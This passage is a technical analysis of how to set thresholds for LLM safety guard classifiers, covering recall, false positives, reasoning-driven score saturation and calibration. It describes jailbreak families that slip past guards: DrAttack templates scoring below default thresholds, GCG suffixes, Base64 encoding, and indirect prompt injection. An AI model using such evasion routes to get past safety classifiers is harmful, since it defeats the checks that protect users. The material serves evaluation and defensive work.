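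In the second example, a higher score doesn't always mean a higher chance of harm. A score of 2 is about 30 times as common among harmful prompts as among benign ones, but a score of 3 is about 8 times as common among benign prompts. Gneiting and Vogel prove that an ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the FPR rises, exactly when the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. They add that curves drawn from real data typically aren't concave. Noise from small samples explains some of this, but a group of disguised attacks that all get middling scores would also make a curve non-concave.

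### What happens when the scores are rescaled

The density f₁ depends on the units of the score. Suppose a developer replaces each score s with h(s), using a smooth, always increasing function h. The old threshold t becomes h(t), and the new density there is f₁(t) / h′(t), where h′(t) is how much h stretches the scale near t. Recall therefore falls more slowly per unit of threshold where the scale is stretched and faster where it is squeezed.

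Rescaling divides the benign density by the same h′(t), so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. The ROC curve doesn't change either, because rescaling preserves the order of the scores. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a short proof.

ShieldGemma's formula divides the gap between the two logits by a temperature, which is a rescaling of this kind. Suppose the gaps follow the first Gaussian example, where both standard deviations are 1, and an operator raises t from 0.5 to 0.6.

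| Temperature | Recall at t = 0.5 | Recall at t = 0.6 | FPR at t = 0.5 | FPR at t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The same rise in t lowers recall by less than 1 point at the lowest temperature and by 33 points at the highest. A plot of recall against t would make the first version look robust and the last one fragile, although all three have the same ROC curve. The rise in t moves the last version much further along that curve, which also removes nine tenths of its false positives.

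To compare how sensitive two classifiers' recall is to the threshold, we therefore need an axis that means the same for both. The FPR is such an axis if both classifiers score the same benign prompts. When the FPR falls from 5% to 1%, the first Gaussian classifier loses 27 points of recall and the second loses more than 80, however their scores are rescaled. The slope per unit of t is still useful to someone who runs a single classifier and wants to know how a small change in its threshold will affect recall.

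### Harmful prompts below the default threshold

*SEA-SafeguardBench* plots its guards against t itself, so the curves can't establish which guard is more sensitive, but they do show where each guard's useful thresholds lie. The F1 peaks near t = 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B mean that 0.5 is too high for many of the harmful prompts. (The third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, hardly responds to the threshold at all.)

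Lowering t raises F1 if the harmful share of the newly flagged prompts is more than half the current F1. This is because each newly flagged prompt adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and each harmful one also adds 2 to the numerator. At an F1 of 0.69, for example, F1 rises if more than about 35% of the newly flagged prompts are harmful.

The general subset of *SEA-SafeguardBench* contains 600 prompts from three English safety benchmarks. Annotators translated the prompts into seven Southeast Asian languages by correcting machine translations. The paper reports AUPRC, F1 and FPR for each language. Harmful and benign prompts are roughly balanced, so recall can be estimated from F1 and FPR.

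| Guard | Language | AUPRC | F1 | FPR | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | English | 0.86 | 0.69 | 13.5% | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Burmese | 0.75 | 0.33 | 8.4% | 0.21 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | English | 0.94 | 0.84 | 12.0% | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Burmese | 0.86 | 0.69 | 10.8% | 0.58 |

When prompts are translated from English into Burmese, ShieldGemma 9B's recall falls by almost two thirds, but its AUPRC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, falls by only about an eighth. Its FPR also falls. Recall and FPR would both fall if translation lowered the scores of harmful and benign prompts alike, leaving more of them below the threshold. In that case, a lower threshold for Burmese would recover part of the lost recall, but not the part caused by worse ranking.

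Because F1 depends on prevalence, it would probably peak at a higher threshold in traffic where harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of prompts were harmful and ShieldGemma 9B kept its English recall and FPR, its F1 would be about 0.08, and lowering the threshold would raise it if 4% of the newly flagged prompts were harmful. But a batch of newly flagged prompts that is half harmful on the benchmark would be only 1% harmful in that traffic. The batch would have to be about 80% harmful on the benchmark to reach 4%.

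Despite results like these, evaluators still use a threshold of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares a new guard with several established families, reports F1 at what it calls the standard threshold of 0.5. It also reports AUPRC, and a large gap between the two scores can be a sign that 0.5 is a poor threshold for that guard.

### A steep fall in one attack family

*Reflex-Guard* (August 2026) contains a clear case of a sudden fall. The researchers trained their embedding-based guard on 13,000 harmful prompts, which people had written to test an AI system, and 13,000 ordinary benign ones. They then tried three kinds of attack that weren't in the training data:

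- 60 prompts with a GCG suffix, a string of near-gibberish that an optimisation program adds to make a model comply
- 100 prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable run of letters and digits
- 60 DrAttack prompts, which break a harmful request into pieces and place them inside a harmless-looking template

At the default threshold of 0.25, the guard in *Reflex-Guard* caught every GCG and Base64 prompt but none of the DrAttack prompts. Mean scores were 0.79 for GCG, 0.63 for Base64 and 0.05 for DrAttack. Without a step that decodes the text first, recall on Base64 prompts fell to 7%. *Reflex-Guard* also reports results for DrAttack at a range of low thresholds, alongside recall on harmful prompts in general.

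| Threshold t | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on DrAttack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 58% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall on harmful prompts in general | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.9% |

All 60 DrAttack scores must lie between 0.03 and 0.07. In that range, raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers recall on DrAttack by an average of 25 points and general recall by about half a point. The paper also gives a range of 0.019 to 0.023 for most DrAttack scores. This range can't be right if a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 prompts, but the threshold sweep is consistent with the reported mean score of 0.05.

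The fall looks steep partly because the threshold is plotted as a probability. In logits, the range from 0.03 to 0.07 runs from −3.5 to −2.6, which is about as wide as the range from 0.25 to 0.45. On a logit axis, recall would still fall from 100% to zero, but less steeply.

Recall might not drop suddenly when plotted against FPR. No benign test prompt scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would catch every DrAttack prompt without any false positives. This is doubtful because the same paper reports a precision of 95.2% at t = 0.25, which implies false positives at that threshold, and lowering t can't remove them. The benign prompts were also ordinary instructions, and few of them are likely to resemble an attack that poses as research or teaching. Real questions from researchers and teachers could score between 0.03 and 0.07, and catching DrAttack would then mean flagging some of them.

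The researchers suggest using a threshold of 0.03 only for prompts that contain typical DrAttack phrases, such as a claim to be a researcher, and leaving the rest at 0.25. This limits the false positives to a smaller group of users. However, it applies the stricter threshold to the legitimate users whose prompts look most like the attack, and an attacker who rewords the template would escape it.

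### What a pooled curve hides

General recall moved so little in that sweep because recall on a mixed test set is a weighted average. If harmful prompts come in several kinds, and kind k makes up a share wₖ of them, then

pooled recall(t) = w₁ × recall₁(t) + w₂ × recall₂(t) + ...

The densities combine with the same weights. A kind of prompt that makes up 2% of the harmful prompts can therefore lower pooled recall by at most 2 points, even if the guard stops catching any of them. Mixing 2% DrAttack prompts into the general set would give a pooled recall of 98.7% at t = 0.03 and 94.6% at t = 0.07. The pooled curve alone would show a gentle fall of about 4 points.

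In deployment, attackers determine the mix of harmful prompts, which may differ from the mix chosen for the test set. Once a template is known to get past the classifier, more people will use it. If half of all harmful prompts were DrAttack prompts, recall at t = 0.07 would be 48%.

An average can also hide a steep fall in recall when the kinds of prompt are much more ordinary. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. The harmful prompts were 520 direct requests for harmful help from AdvBench and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, which was built to expose excessive refusals. XSTest pairs its unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that contain similar alarming words. The mean score was 0.98 for AdvBench, 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts and 0.14 for the safe ones.

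One tested version of the filter blocked prompts scoring at least 0.5, and another blocked outright only those scoring at least 0.9. Counting the prompts each version blocked at the input gives recall and FPR at the two thresholds.

| Prompts | Blocked at t = 0.5 | Blocked at t = 0.9 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 517 of 520 (99.4%) | 510 of 520 (98.1%) | −1.3 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) | −15.0 |
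| All harmful | 698 of 720 (96.9%) | 661 of 720 (91.8%) | −5.1 |
| XSTest, safe | 24 of 250 (9.6%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) | −9.2 |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers recall more than ten times as much on the unsafe XSTest prompts as on AdvBench. Recall falls by about 1.6 points on XSTest for each point of FPR removed, compared with 0.14 points on AdvBench. A team that tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the change hardly affects recall. The pooled drop of 5.1 points describes neither set and mostly reflects AdvBench's 72% share of the harmful prompts.

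How quickly recall falls depends on how the prompts are worded. XSTest labels a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo as safe and a question about ways of executing a person as unsafe, but both scored 0.88, so no threshold can separate them. AdvBench prompts state their harmful purpose openly, so almost all of them score above 0.9, and recall starts to fall only at very high thresholds.

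Cognetti and Krishnamachari's sweep plots the share of harmful prompts that the chatbot answered. This makes the filter look less sensitive to the threshold than it is, because the chatbot refuses some of the harmful prompts that the filter lets through. At t = 0.9, the filter let through 10 AdvBench prompts and the chatbot refused 5 of them, so half of the filter's misses would not appear in the plot. The filter also let through 49 unsafe XSTest prompts, of which the chatbot refused only 7. Measuring the filter's recall requires counting the prompts it blocked, separately for each kind of prompt.

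## Why recall sometimes hardly changes

Suppose two guards both have a recall of 0.90 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Over that range, guard A has an FPR of 0.005 and guard B has an FPR of 0.15. A plot of recall against the threshold shows the same flat line for both. But if 1% of prompts are harmful, about 65% of guard A's flags are correct, compared with about 6% of guard B's.

A flat stretch in a recall curve doesn't show where benign prompts score. Guards A and B both score 90% of harmful prompts at 0.9 or higher and the other 10% below 0.1, so their recall is 90% at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Guard A also scores 99.5% of benign prompts below 0.1, so its scores are well *separated* and the exact threshold within that range hardly matters. Guard B scores 15% of benign prompts at 0.9 or higher, so it wrongly flags at least 15% of them at any threshold in the range.

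A threshold above 0.9 can help guard B only if harmful prompts tend to score higher than benign ones within that range. If the benign prompts there score around 0.93 and the harmful ones around 0.99, t = 0.97 removes most of the false positives. But guard B's scores may be *saturated*, meaning almost all of them are near 0 or 1. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, guard B has only three operating points: it can flag nothing, flag everything, or flag 90% of harmful prompts and 15% of benign ones.

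No threshold then gives an FPR of 1%. The operator could reach that rate only by ignoring 14 out of every 15 flags at random, which would cut recall to 0.06. In general, if a guard has only two possible scores, with recall R and false-positive rate F, ignoring flags at random to reach a lower rate b reduces recall to R × b / F. This is a useful baseline because a guard whose top scores do anything to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones should beat it.

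In the extreme case, a program flags every prompt at every threshold, so its recall and FPR are always 1.00. Real detectors can come close to this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested Deepset's prompt-injection detector at its default setting. The detector flagged at least 96.6% of the attacks in each of four categories, but also 82.4% of benign prompts.

Raising the threshold t can also lower the FPR with almost no loss of recall. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results on AdvBench came close to this. A plot of recall against t should therefore always include the FPR.

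### A flat curve with many false positives

Gemma-3-it 27B, the third model in the threshold plots of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, resembles guard B. Its performance hardly changed with the threshold, and it favoured recall over precision at every setting. It is a general chat model from Google, not a guard trained for the task. The researchers gave it a list of 14 harm categories and told it to answer "Safe" or "Harmful".

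The benchmark's F1 scores and FPRs show the extent of this. Recall can be calculated from them and the prompt counts in the general subset, which has 349 harmful and 251 benign prompts in each language.

| Language | FPR | F1 | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.2% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Thai | 51.4% | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Tamil | 63.3% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Burmese | 70.5% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Any language, flagging everything | 100% | 0.74 | 1.00 |

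Gemma's recall is almost the same in all four languages, although it wrongly flags far more benign prompts in Burmese than in English. F1 isn't much help in judging these false positives either. In English, Gemma's F1 is about the same as that of Llama Guard 3 8B, which has a false positive rate of 12.0%. In Burmese, Gemma's F1 is only slightly better than that of a program that flags every prompt.

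Gemma's scores probably aren't completely saturated. A guard that gave only two distinct scores and had Gemma's English operating point would have an average precision of 0.75, or an AUPRC of 0.87 if the software joined the points with straight lines. Gemma's reported AUPRC of 0.89 is higher than both, so its scores contain some ranking information beyond a two-way split. To use it, an operator would probably need thresholds very close to 1, which an ordinary plot from 0 to 1 can't show.

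Recall sometimes hardly changes partly because guards rarely give middling scores, even to prompts that people find ambiguous. *SEA-SafeguardBench* has a "sensitive" label for prompts that are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. All three models the researchers examined often scored these prompts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, although they had expected scores near the middle.

### How written reasoning saturates the score

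Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, so the score is the probability of "unsafe" given both the prompt and the chain. The chain usually already contains the conclusion, such as a sentence explaining that the prompt asks for help with a crime. In the guard's training examples, "unsafe" nearly always follows a sentence like that, so the model gives the word a probability close to 1. The score mostly reflects how clearly the chain states its conclusion, even if the prompt is borderline.

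With x for the prompt and c for a chain, the probability that the guard ends up answering "unsafe" is

P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(unsafe | x, c)

where the sum runs over all the chains the guard might write. Suppose that 70% of the possible chains for a borderline prompt conclude that it is unsafe. The sum is then about 0.7, but a guard that writes one chain and reads the score from it will report a number near 0 or near 1. The uncertainty lies in which chain the guard happens to write, and the score leaves that out.

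In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly by cutting off the reasoning chain after each token, adding the opening of the verdict, and recording the probability of "unsafe". For one safe prompt, this probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. When they averaged over many false positives, it rose steadily towards certainty in several models. Some rise was inevitable because they had selected cases that ended above 50%, but that doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 100%.

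Writing several reasoning chains and averaging their scores would help little, because the chains seldom disagree. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an experiment with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that handles text and images and writes about 238 tokens per verdict. Two chains written for the same input led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The average over several chains would therefore still be 0 or 1 for most inputs.

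A likely reason is that the verdict is largely determined before the model writes its reasoning chain. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a linear probe on a text guard's activations at the verdict, then applied it to activations from early in the chain. The probe gave nearly the same answer at both points. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chatbots. Once a chatbot had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations seldom changed whether it refused a request. This evidence is less direct because it concerns chatbot refusals rather than guard scores.

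These findings fit the rising probabilities that Chegini and colleagues measured. An early lean towards "unsafe" can settle the verdict while the score is still moderate, and the rest of the chain then raises the score to near-certainty. But Chegini and colleagues also found cases where reasoning reversed the verdict. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others.

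Saturation greatly reduces recall when the FPR must be low. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL-3B's scores were at 0 or 1, and that the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at an FPR of 1%. A guard with only two scores and a fixed FPR of 10% would do equally well if nine in ten of its flags were dropped at random. The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, produces a smoother range of scores in a single pass, without writing a reasoning chain.

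That comparison is limited because it covers only one reasoning guard, and the two guards differ in their underlying model and training objective as well as in whether they reason. The experiments also ran in bfloat16, so rounding may have created some of the ties. Na, who wrote both papers, reports a similar loss of recall for a text-only reasoning guard.

### Recall with and without reasoning

The broadest evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues, who ran the same models with reasoning turned on and off. The models judged whether prompts and chatbot replies were safe and, in a second task, detected answers that a source document doesn't support. They included ordinary chat models, models built to reason at length, and models fine-tuned for each task. In both modes, the researchers used the normalised probability of the verdict word as the score.

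The table gives their average results, in percent, on nine safety datasets. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% FPR with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
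| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |

Reasoning lowered recall at a 1% FPR for all six models, by about 2 to 26 points, but improved accuracy for five of them. An evaluation at t = 0.5 would therefore usually favour reasoning, even though a service that needed a 1% FPR would do better without it. The difference in recall mostly disappears at looser settings. At a 15% FPR, turning reasoning on or off changed recall by at most 1.3 points for the four larger models without fine-tuning.

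Even the gain in accuracy from written reasoning may depend on how developers train the guard. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

At t = 0.5, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a reasoning guard, had a recall of 76.9% and an FPR of 15.3%. Tightening the threshold reduced recall to 46.0% at an FPR of 5%, and to 13.8% at 1%. Dropping flags at random to reach the same FPRs would have left recall at about 25% and 5%. So although the model's scores were polarised, its ranking of the highest-scoring prompts still helped somewhat to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

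On one dataset, the model's ranking of high-scoring replies was worse than random. When it judged chatbot replies from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it had a recall of 89.0% and an FPR of 44.1% at t = 0.5. Raising the threshold until the FPR fell to 5% cut recall to 0.4%, whereas removing flags at random would have left about 10%. The replies with the highest scores were mostly harmless, so a higher threshold removed the correct flags first.

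Reasoning can also help at a low FPR if the guard makes few false positives, because the single operating point available with saturated scores is then already close to the one the operator wants. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 used in the second task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an FPR of 2.4% at t = 0.5. Its recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

Chegini and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores, which can break ties between prompts. Suppose the score with reasoning is always 0 (safe) or 1 (harmful), and let s be the score without reasoning. The average is then s/2 for prompts that scored 0 with reasoning and 0.5 + s/2 for prompts that scored 1. The score with reasoning sorts prompts into two groups, and s ranks them within each group.

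On CovidQA, averaging the two modes raised recall at a 1% FPR to 79.2%, better than either mode alone. The benefit was much smaller on the safety data, where averaging gave the five models without fine-tuning between 3 points less recall and about 1 point more than turning reasoning off. An operator who only needs a low FPR gains little from running both modes.

The other remedy was to add a sentence telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning on and the percentage set to 90%, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% FPR on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Recall was generally still higher without reasoning.

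### Judges that return only a verdict

Developers often use a general chat model as a judge by describing the kind of input they want to catch and asking for a verdict. If the program keeps only the word the model writes, there is no score to apply a threshold to, so each wording of the instructions gives a single operating point.

Fomin tested four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The model had to detect indirect prompt injections, which reach an AI agent through material such as an email or tool output. The test had 10,054 prompts from three attack datasets and three benign ones.

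| Instructions to the judge | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as the threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the model the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Someone who tested only one of these wordings could have concluded that the judge caught almost none of the attacks or nearly all of them, depending on the wording. With the security-analyst wording, the judge flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in one dataset, a severe problem that the average for that wording hides. A probe trained on the same model's activations had a recall of 68.2% at an FPR of 3.4%, well above the judge's 46.0% at nearly the same FPR.

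Changing the wording to name the threat raised recall and lowered the FPR at the same time, which moving a threshold can't do. The wording affected how well the judge could tell attacks from benign prompts, as well as how readily it flagged prompts in general. An operator who needs an FPR between those of two wordings could choose one of them at random for each prompt. For example, using the worked examples for one prompt in six and naming the threat for the rest would give an FPR of about 1% and a recall of about 27%.

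Fomin's conclusion that such a judge can't be thresholded smoothly holds when the judge returns only text. A developer with access to the logits can compute a score from the two verdict words, as for any guard model, but that score may still be nearly flat, as Gemma's was.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is a poor substitute for using token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. Without reasoning, its average recall at a 1% FPR was 10.0% using the stated numbers and 30.6% using token probabilities. On several datasets, the stated numbers gave a recall of zero. Both scores ranked examples in a broadly similar order, but the model used so few different numbers that many examples tied, so the operator couldn't set the threshold finely enough.

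Some commercial services have the same limitation by design. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Google's Model Armor returns one of 4 levels, LakeraGuard one of 5 and Azure AI Content Safety one of 8. The researchers converted Model Armor's levels to scores of 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Recall does not change between t = 0.34 and t = 0.66 because no score falls there. Apart from flagging everything or nothing, a Model Armor operator has three settings.

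### Finding the cause of a flat curve

An evaluator can find out why a recall curve is flat from the scores of a labelled test set.

1. **Plot the harmful and benign scores as two histograms on a logit axis.** If the guard's scores are separated, the two groups form humps with a gap between them. If many benign prompts lie under the harmful hump, no threshold in the gap can remove those false positives. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999, which look identical on a probability axis, are far apart on this one. The original logits work best, since a score that has been rounded to exactly 1 has an infinite logit.

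2. **Count the distinct scores, and count how many prompts share each of the most common ones.** A guard with k distinct scores has at most k + 1 operating points on that test set, including flagging everything and flagging nothing. A large number of distinct scores isn't sufficient, because most prompts may still be tied at the top or bottom.

3. **List the FPRs that the guard can reach, with the recall at each.** These are the rows of the threshold sweep. If guard B has only two scores, its list is 0%, 15% and 100%, and an operator who needs 1% can stop there. A list that begins 0%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.9% offers real choices, provided that recall at those points is better than random thinning would give.

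Chegini and colleagues found from logit histograms of QwQ-32B that reasoning spread the scores of both safe and unsafe examples further towards the extremes. More safe examples therefore had very high scores, which raised the threshold needed for an FPR of 1% and lowered recall. The model's accuracy at t = 0.5 did not reflect this drop in recall.

A separated result applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test set, since a guard can still give an unfamiliar attack a score near 0. Rescaling the scores can't fix a saturated result when prompts have equal logits, because those prompts stay tied. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that learns when to reason, describes a similar problem in training. When the verdict probabilities are saturated, a method that relies on the model's confidence adds nearly the same constant every time. If the ties remain at full precision, the operator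 needs a different score, and the easiest one to try is the score the guard gives with its written reasoning turned off.

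## Choosing a threshold from limited data

A threshold sweep lists the operating points a guard can reach, and the operator then needs a rule for choosing one. The labelled prompts used to make this choice form the *threshold-setting set*. They must be separate from the test prompts, because the threshold that does best on one set of prompts usually does so partly by luck. In the 20-prompt example, F1 is highest at t = 0.12, but removing the one harmful prompt that scored 0.12 moves the best threshold to 0.30.

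### Four rules

There are four common rules, and they need different information.

- Maximise F1, or a variant called F-beta that weights precision and recall unequally. The harmful and benign prompts must be in the same proportions as in the service's traffic.
- Minimise expected cost. The operator must put a price on a miss and on a false alarm, and needs either calibrated scores or an estimate of prevalence.
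- Hold an FPR budget, by taking the lowest threshold with an FPR of at most, say, 1%. This needs only benign prompts, but they must resemble the service's own.
- Hold a recall floor, by taking the highest threshold that still catches, say, 90% of harmful prompts. This needs harmful prompts like the ones attackers will send.

The table applies the rules to the first Gaussian classifier, whose benign scores have a mean of 0 and harmful scores a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The cost rule here counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

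| Rule | t at 50% prevalence | Recall | FPR | t at 1% prevalence | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise F1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 20% | 2.47 | 0.32 | 0.7% |
| Minimise cost | −0.50 | 0.99 | 69% | 1.80 | 0.58 | 3.6% |
| FPR of at most 1% | 2.33 | 0.37 | 1% | 2.33 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Recall of at least 90% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 24% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 24% |

The budget and the floor give the same threshold at both prevalences, because each depends on only one group of prompts. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, gives an example that matches these two score distributions. A 5% FPR budget keeps the threshold at 1.65 regardless of the proportion of positives. Minimising the total number of errors instead gives a threshold of 1 when the two groups are the same size and 0.65 when positives are twice as common as negatives,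 which raises the FPR from 16% to 25.7%.

An FPR budget still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At an FPR of 1%, the ROC curve of the Gaussian classifier has a slope of 14. At 1% prevalence there are 99 benign prompts for every harmful one, so this threshold minimises expected loss if a miss is about 7 (99/14) times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, a miss would have to be about 70 times as bad. An operator who keeps the same budget as harmful prompts become rarer is in effect treating each miss as more serious.

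F-beta also contains a cost ratio:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

In the Fβ score, a miss counts β² times as much as a false positive, and β = 1 gives F1. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) describes a detector that reads a chatbot's activations and blocks harmful prompts. The paper uses β = 0.2 to avoid excessive refusals, so a miss counts only a twenty-fifth as much as a false positive. The resulting threshold for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.88. On the 20 prompts, F1 selects t = 0.12, while β = 0.2 would select t = 0.84, where the classifier flags no benign prompts.

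### Deriving the cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular prompt is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the prompt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p × c_FN ≥ (1 − p) × c_FP

Rearranging gives p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). If the score is calibrated, then p is the score itself, so the best threshold is

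t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the filter should flag a prompt that has only a 5% chance of being harmful.

Prevalence affects whether the score is calibrated, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a score is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, but only 1% of real traffic is harmful. The odds of harm at every score are 99 times lower in real traffic than the score indicates. Odds of 1 to 20 in real traffic, a probability of 0.048, correspond to odds of 99 to 20 on the test set, so the right threshold on the original scores is 0.83. An operator who used 0.048 would flag far too many prompts.

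Without calibrated scores, the operator can still sweep the threshold and choose the one with the lowest value of

π × c_FN × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × c_FP × FPR

where π is the expected prevalence. On the 20 prompts, with a cost ratio of 20, this selects t = 0.04 if half of all prompts are harmful and t = 0.84 if 1% are.

The rule also assumes that each kind of error always does the same amount of harm. This is a poor assumption when people review the flagged prompts, because an extra false alarm does little harm when the queue is short but can delay the review of a real attack when it is full.

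### Why the F1 threshold moves

With calibrated scores, lowering the threshold t slightly flags new prompts whose harmful share equals their score, which is about t. This raises F1 only while that share is above half of F1, so lowering t stops helping when t reaches half of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the F1-optimal threshold for calibrated scores is exactly half the best achievable F1, and therefore never above 0.5.

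The Gaussian classifier's best F1 is 0.84 at 50% prevalence and 0.32 at 1%, so the threshold on its calibrated score falls from 0.42 to 0.16. But the calibrated scores fall even further, so the filter requires much stronger evidence to flag a prompt, as the table shows.

The cost rule uses a fixed threshold, but the F1 rule uses one that depends on all the other prompts. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a prompt with a 10% chance of being positive. The F1 rule flags it if every other prompt in the batch has a lower chance. If the others all have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same prompt passes. They also prove that if a classifier gives every prompt the same score, the F1 rule flags everything, however rare harm is. These are good reasons not to use F1 to set the threshold of a live filter.

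### Calibrated scores and temperature scaling

The cost formula is only as reliable as the score's calibration, so an operator who uses it has to check that calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a measure called *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. For example, suppose one of two bins holds 800 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other holds 200 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

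A guard can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If it gave every prompt a score equal to the prevalence, its ECE would be zero, but it couldn't rank prompts. ECE can also hide errors that affect decisions under the cost rule. ECE here bins prompts by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, so scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both count as 95% confidence and share a bin. Overconfidence at one end can then cancel underconfidence at the other, even though a threshold of 0.048 depends only on the low end.

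Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that guard models were overconfident, and also measured their expected calibration error (ECE) on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and the first Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so its scores were poorly calibrated even though it classified these prompts well. Newer guards have since replaced several of these models.

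The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which adjusts the temperature T, the constant that divides the logit gap in ShieldGemma's formula. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the standard way to fit T, which is to run the model on a fresh labelled set and choose the value that makes the correct labels most probable. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. With little data the fit can go badly wrong. If the guard makes no mistakes on the labelled set, the best-fitting T is zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

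Temperature scaling, like any rescaling that preserves order, leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged. For two classes, it also leaves every decision at t = 0.5 unchanged, because the logit gaps keep their signs. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only method that rescales the logits linearly without changing any predicted label.

Any other fixed threshold flags a different set of prompts after scaling. With T = 2, a prompt needs an old score of 0.988 to reach a new score of 0.9, so a filter set at 0.9 catches fewer harmful prompts than before. An old score of 0.0025 becomes 0.048, so a filter set at 0.048 flags many more prompts. An operator who changes T therefore has to choose t again. If the operator chooses t to meet an FPR budget, the new threshold flags exactly the same prompts as the old one.

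Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in prevalence. A drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% requires subtracting about 4.6 from every logit gap, but temperature scaling only multiplies them all by the same positive number. Platt scaling, the older method that Guo and colleagues simplified, can also shift the gaps because it multiplies each one by a fitted number and then adds another.

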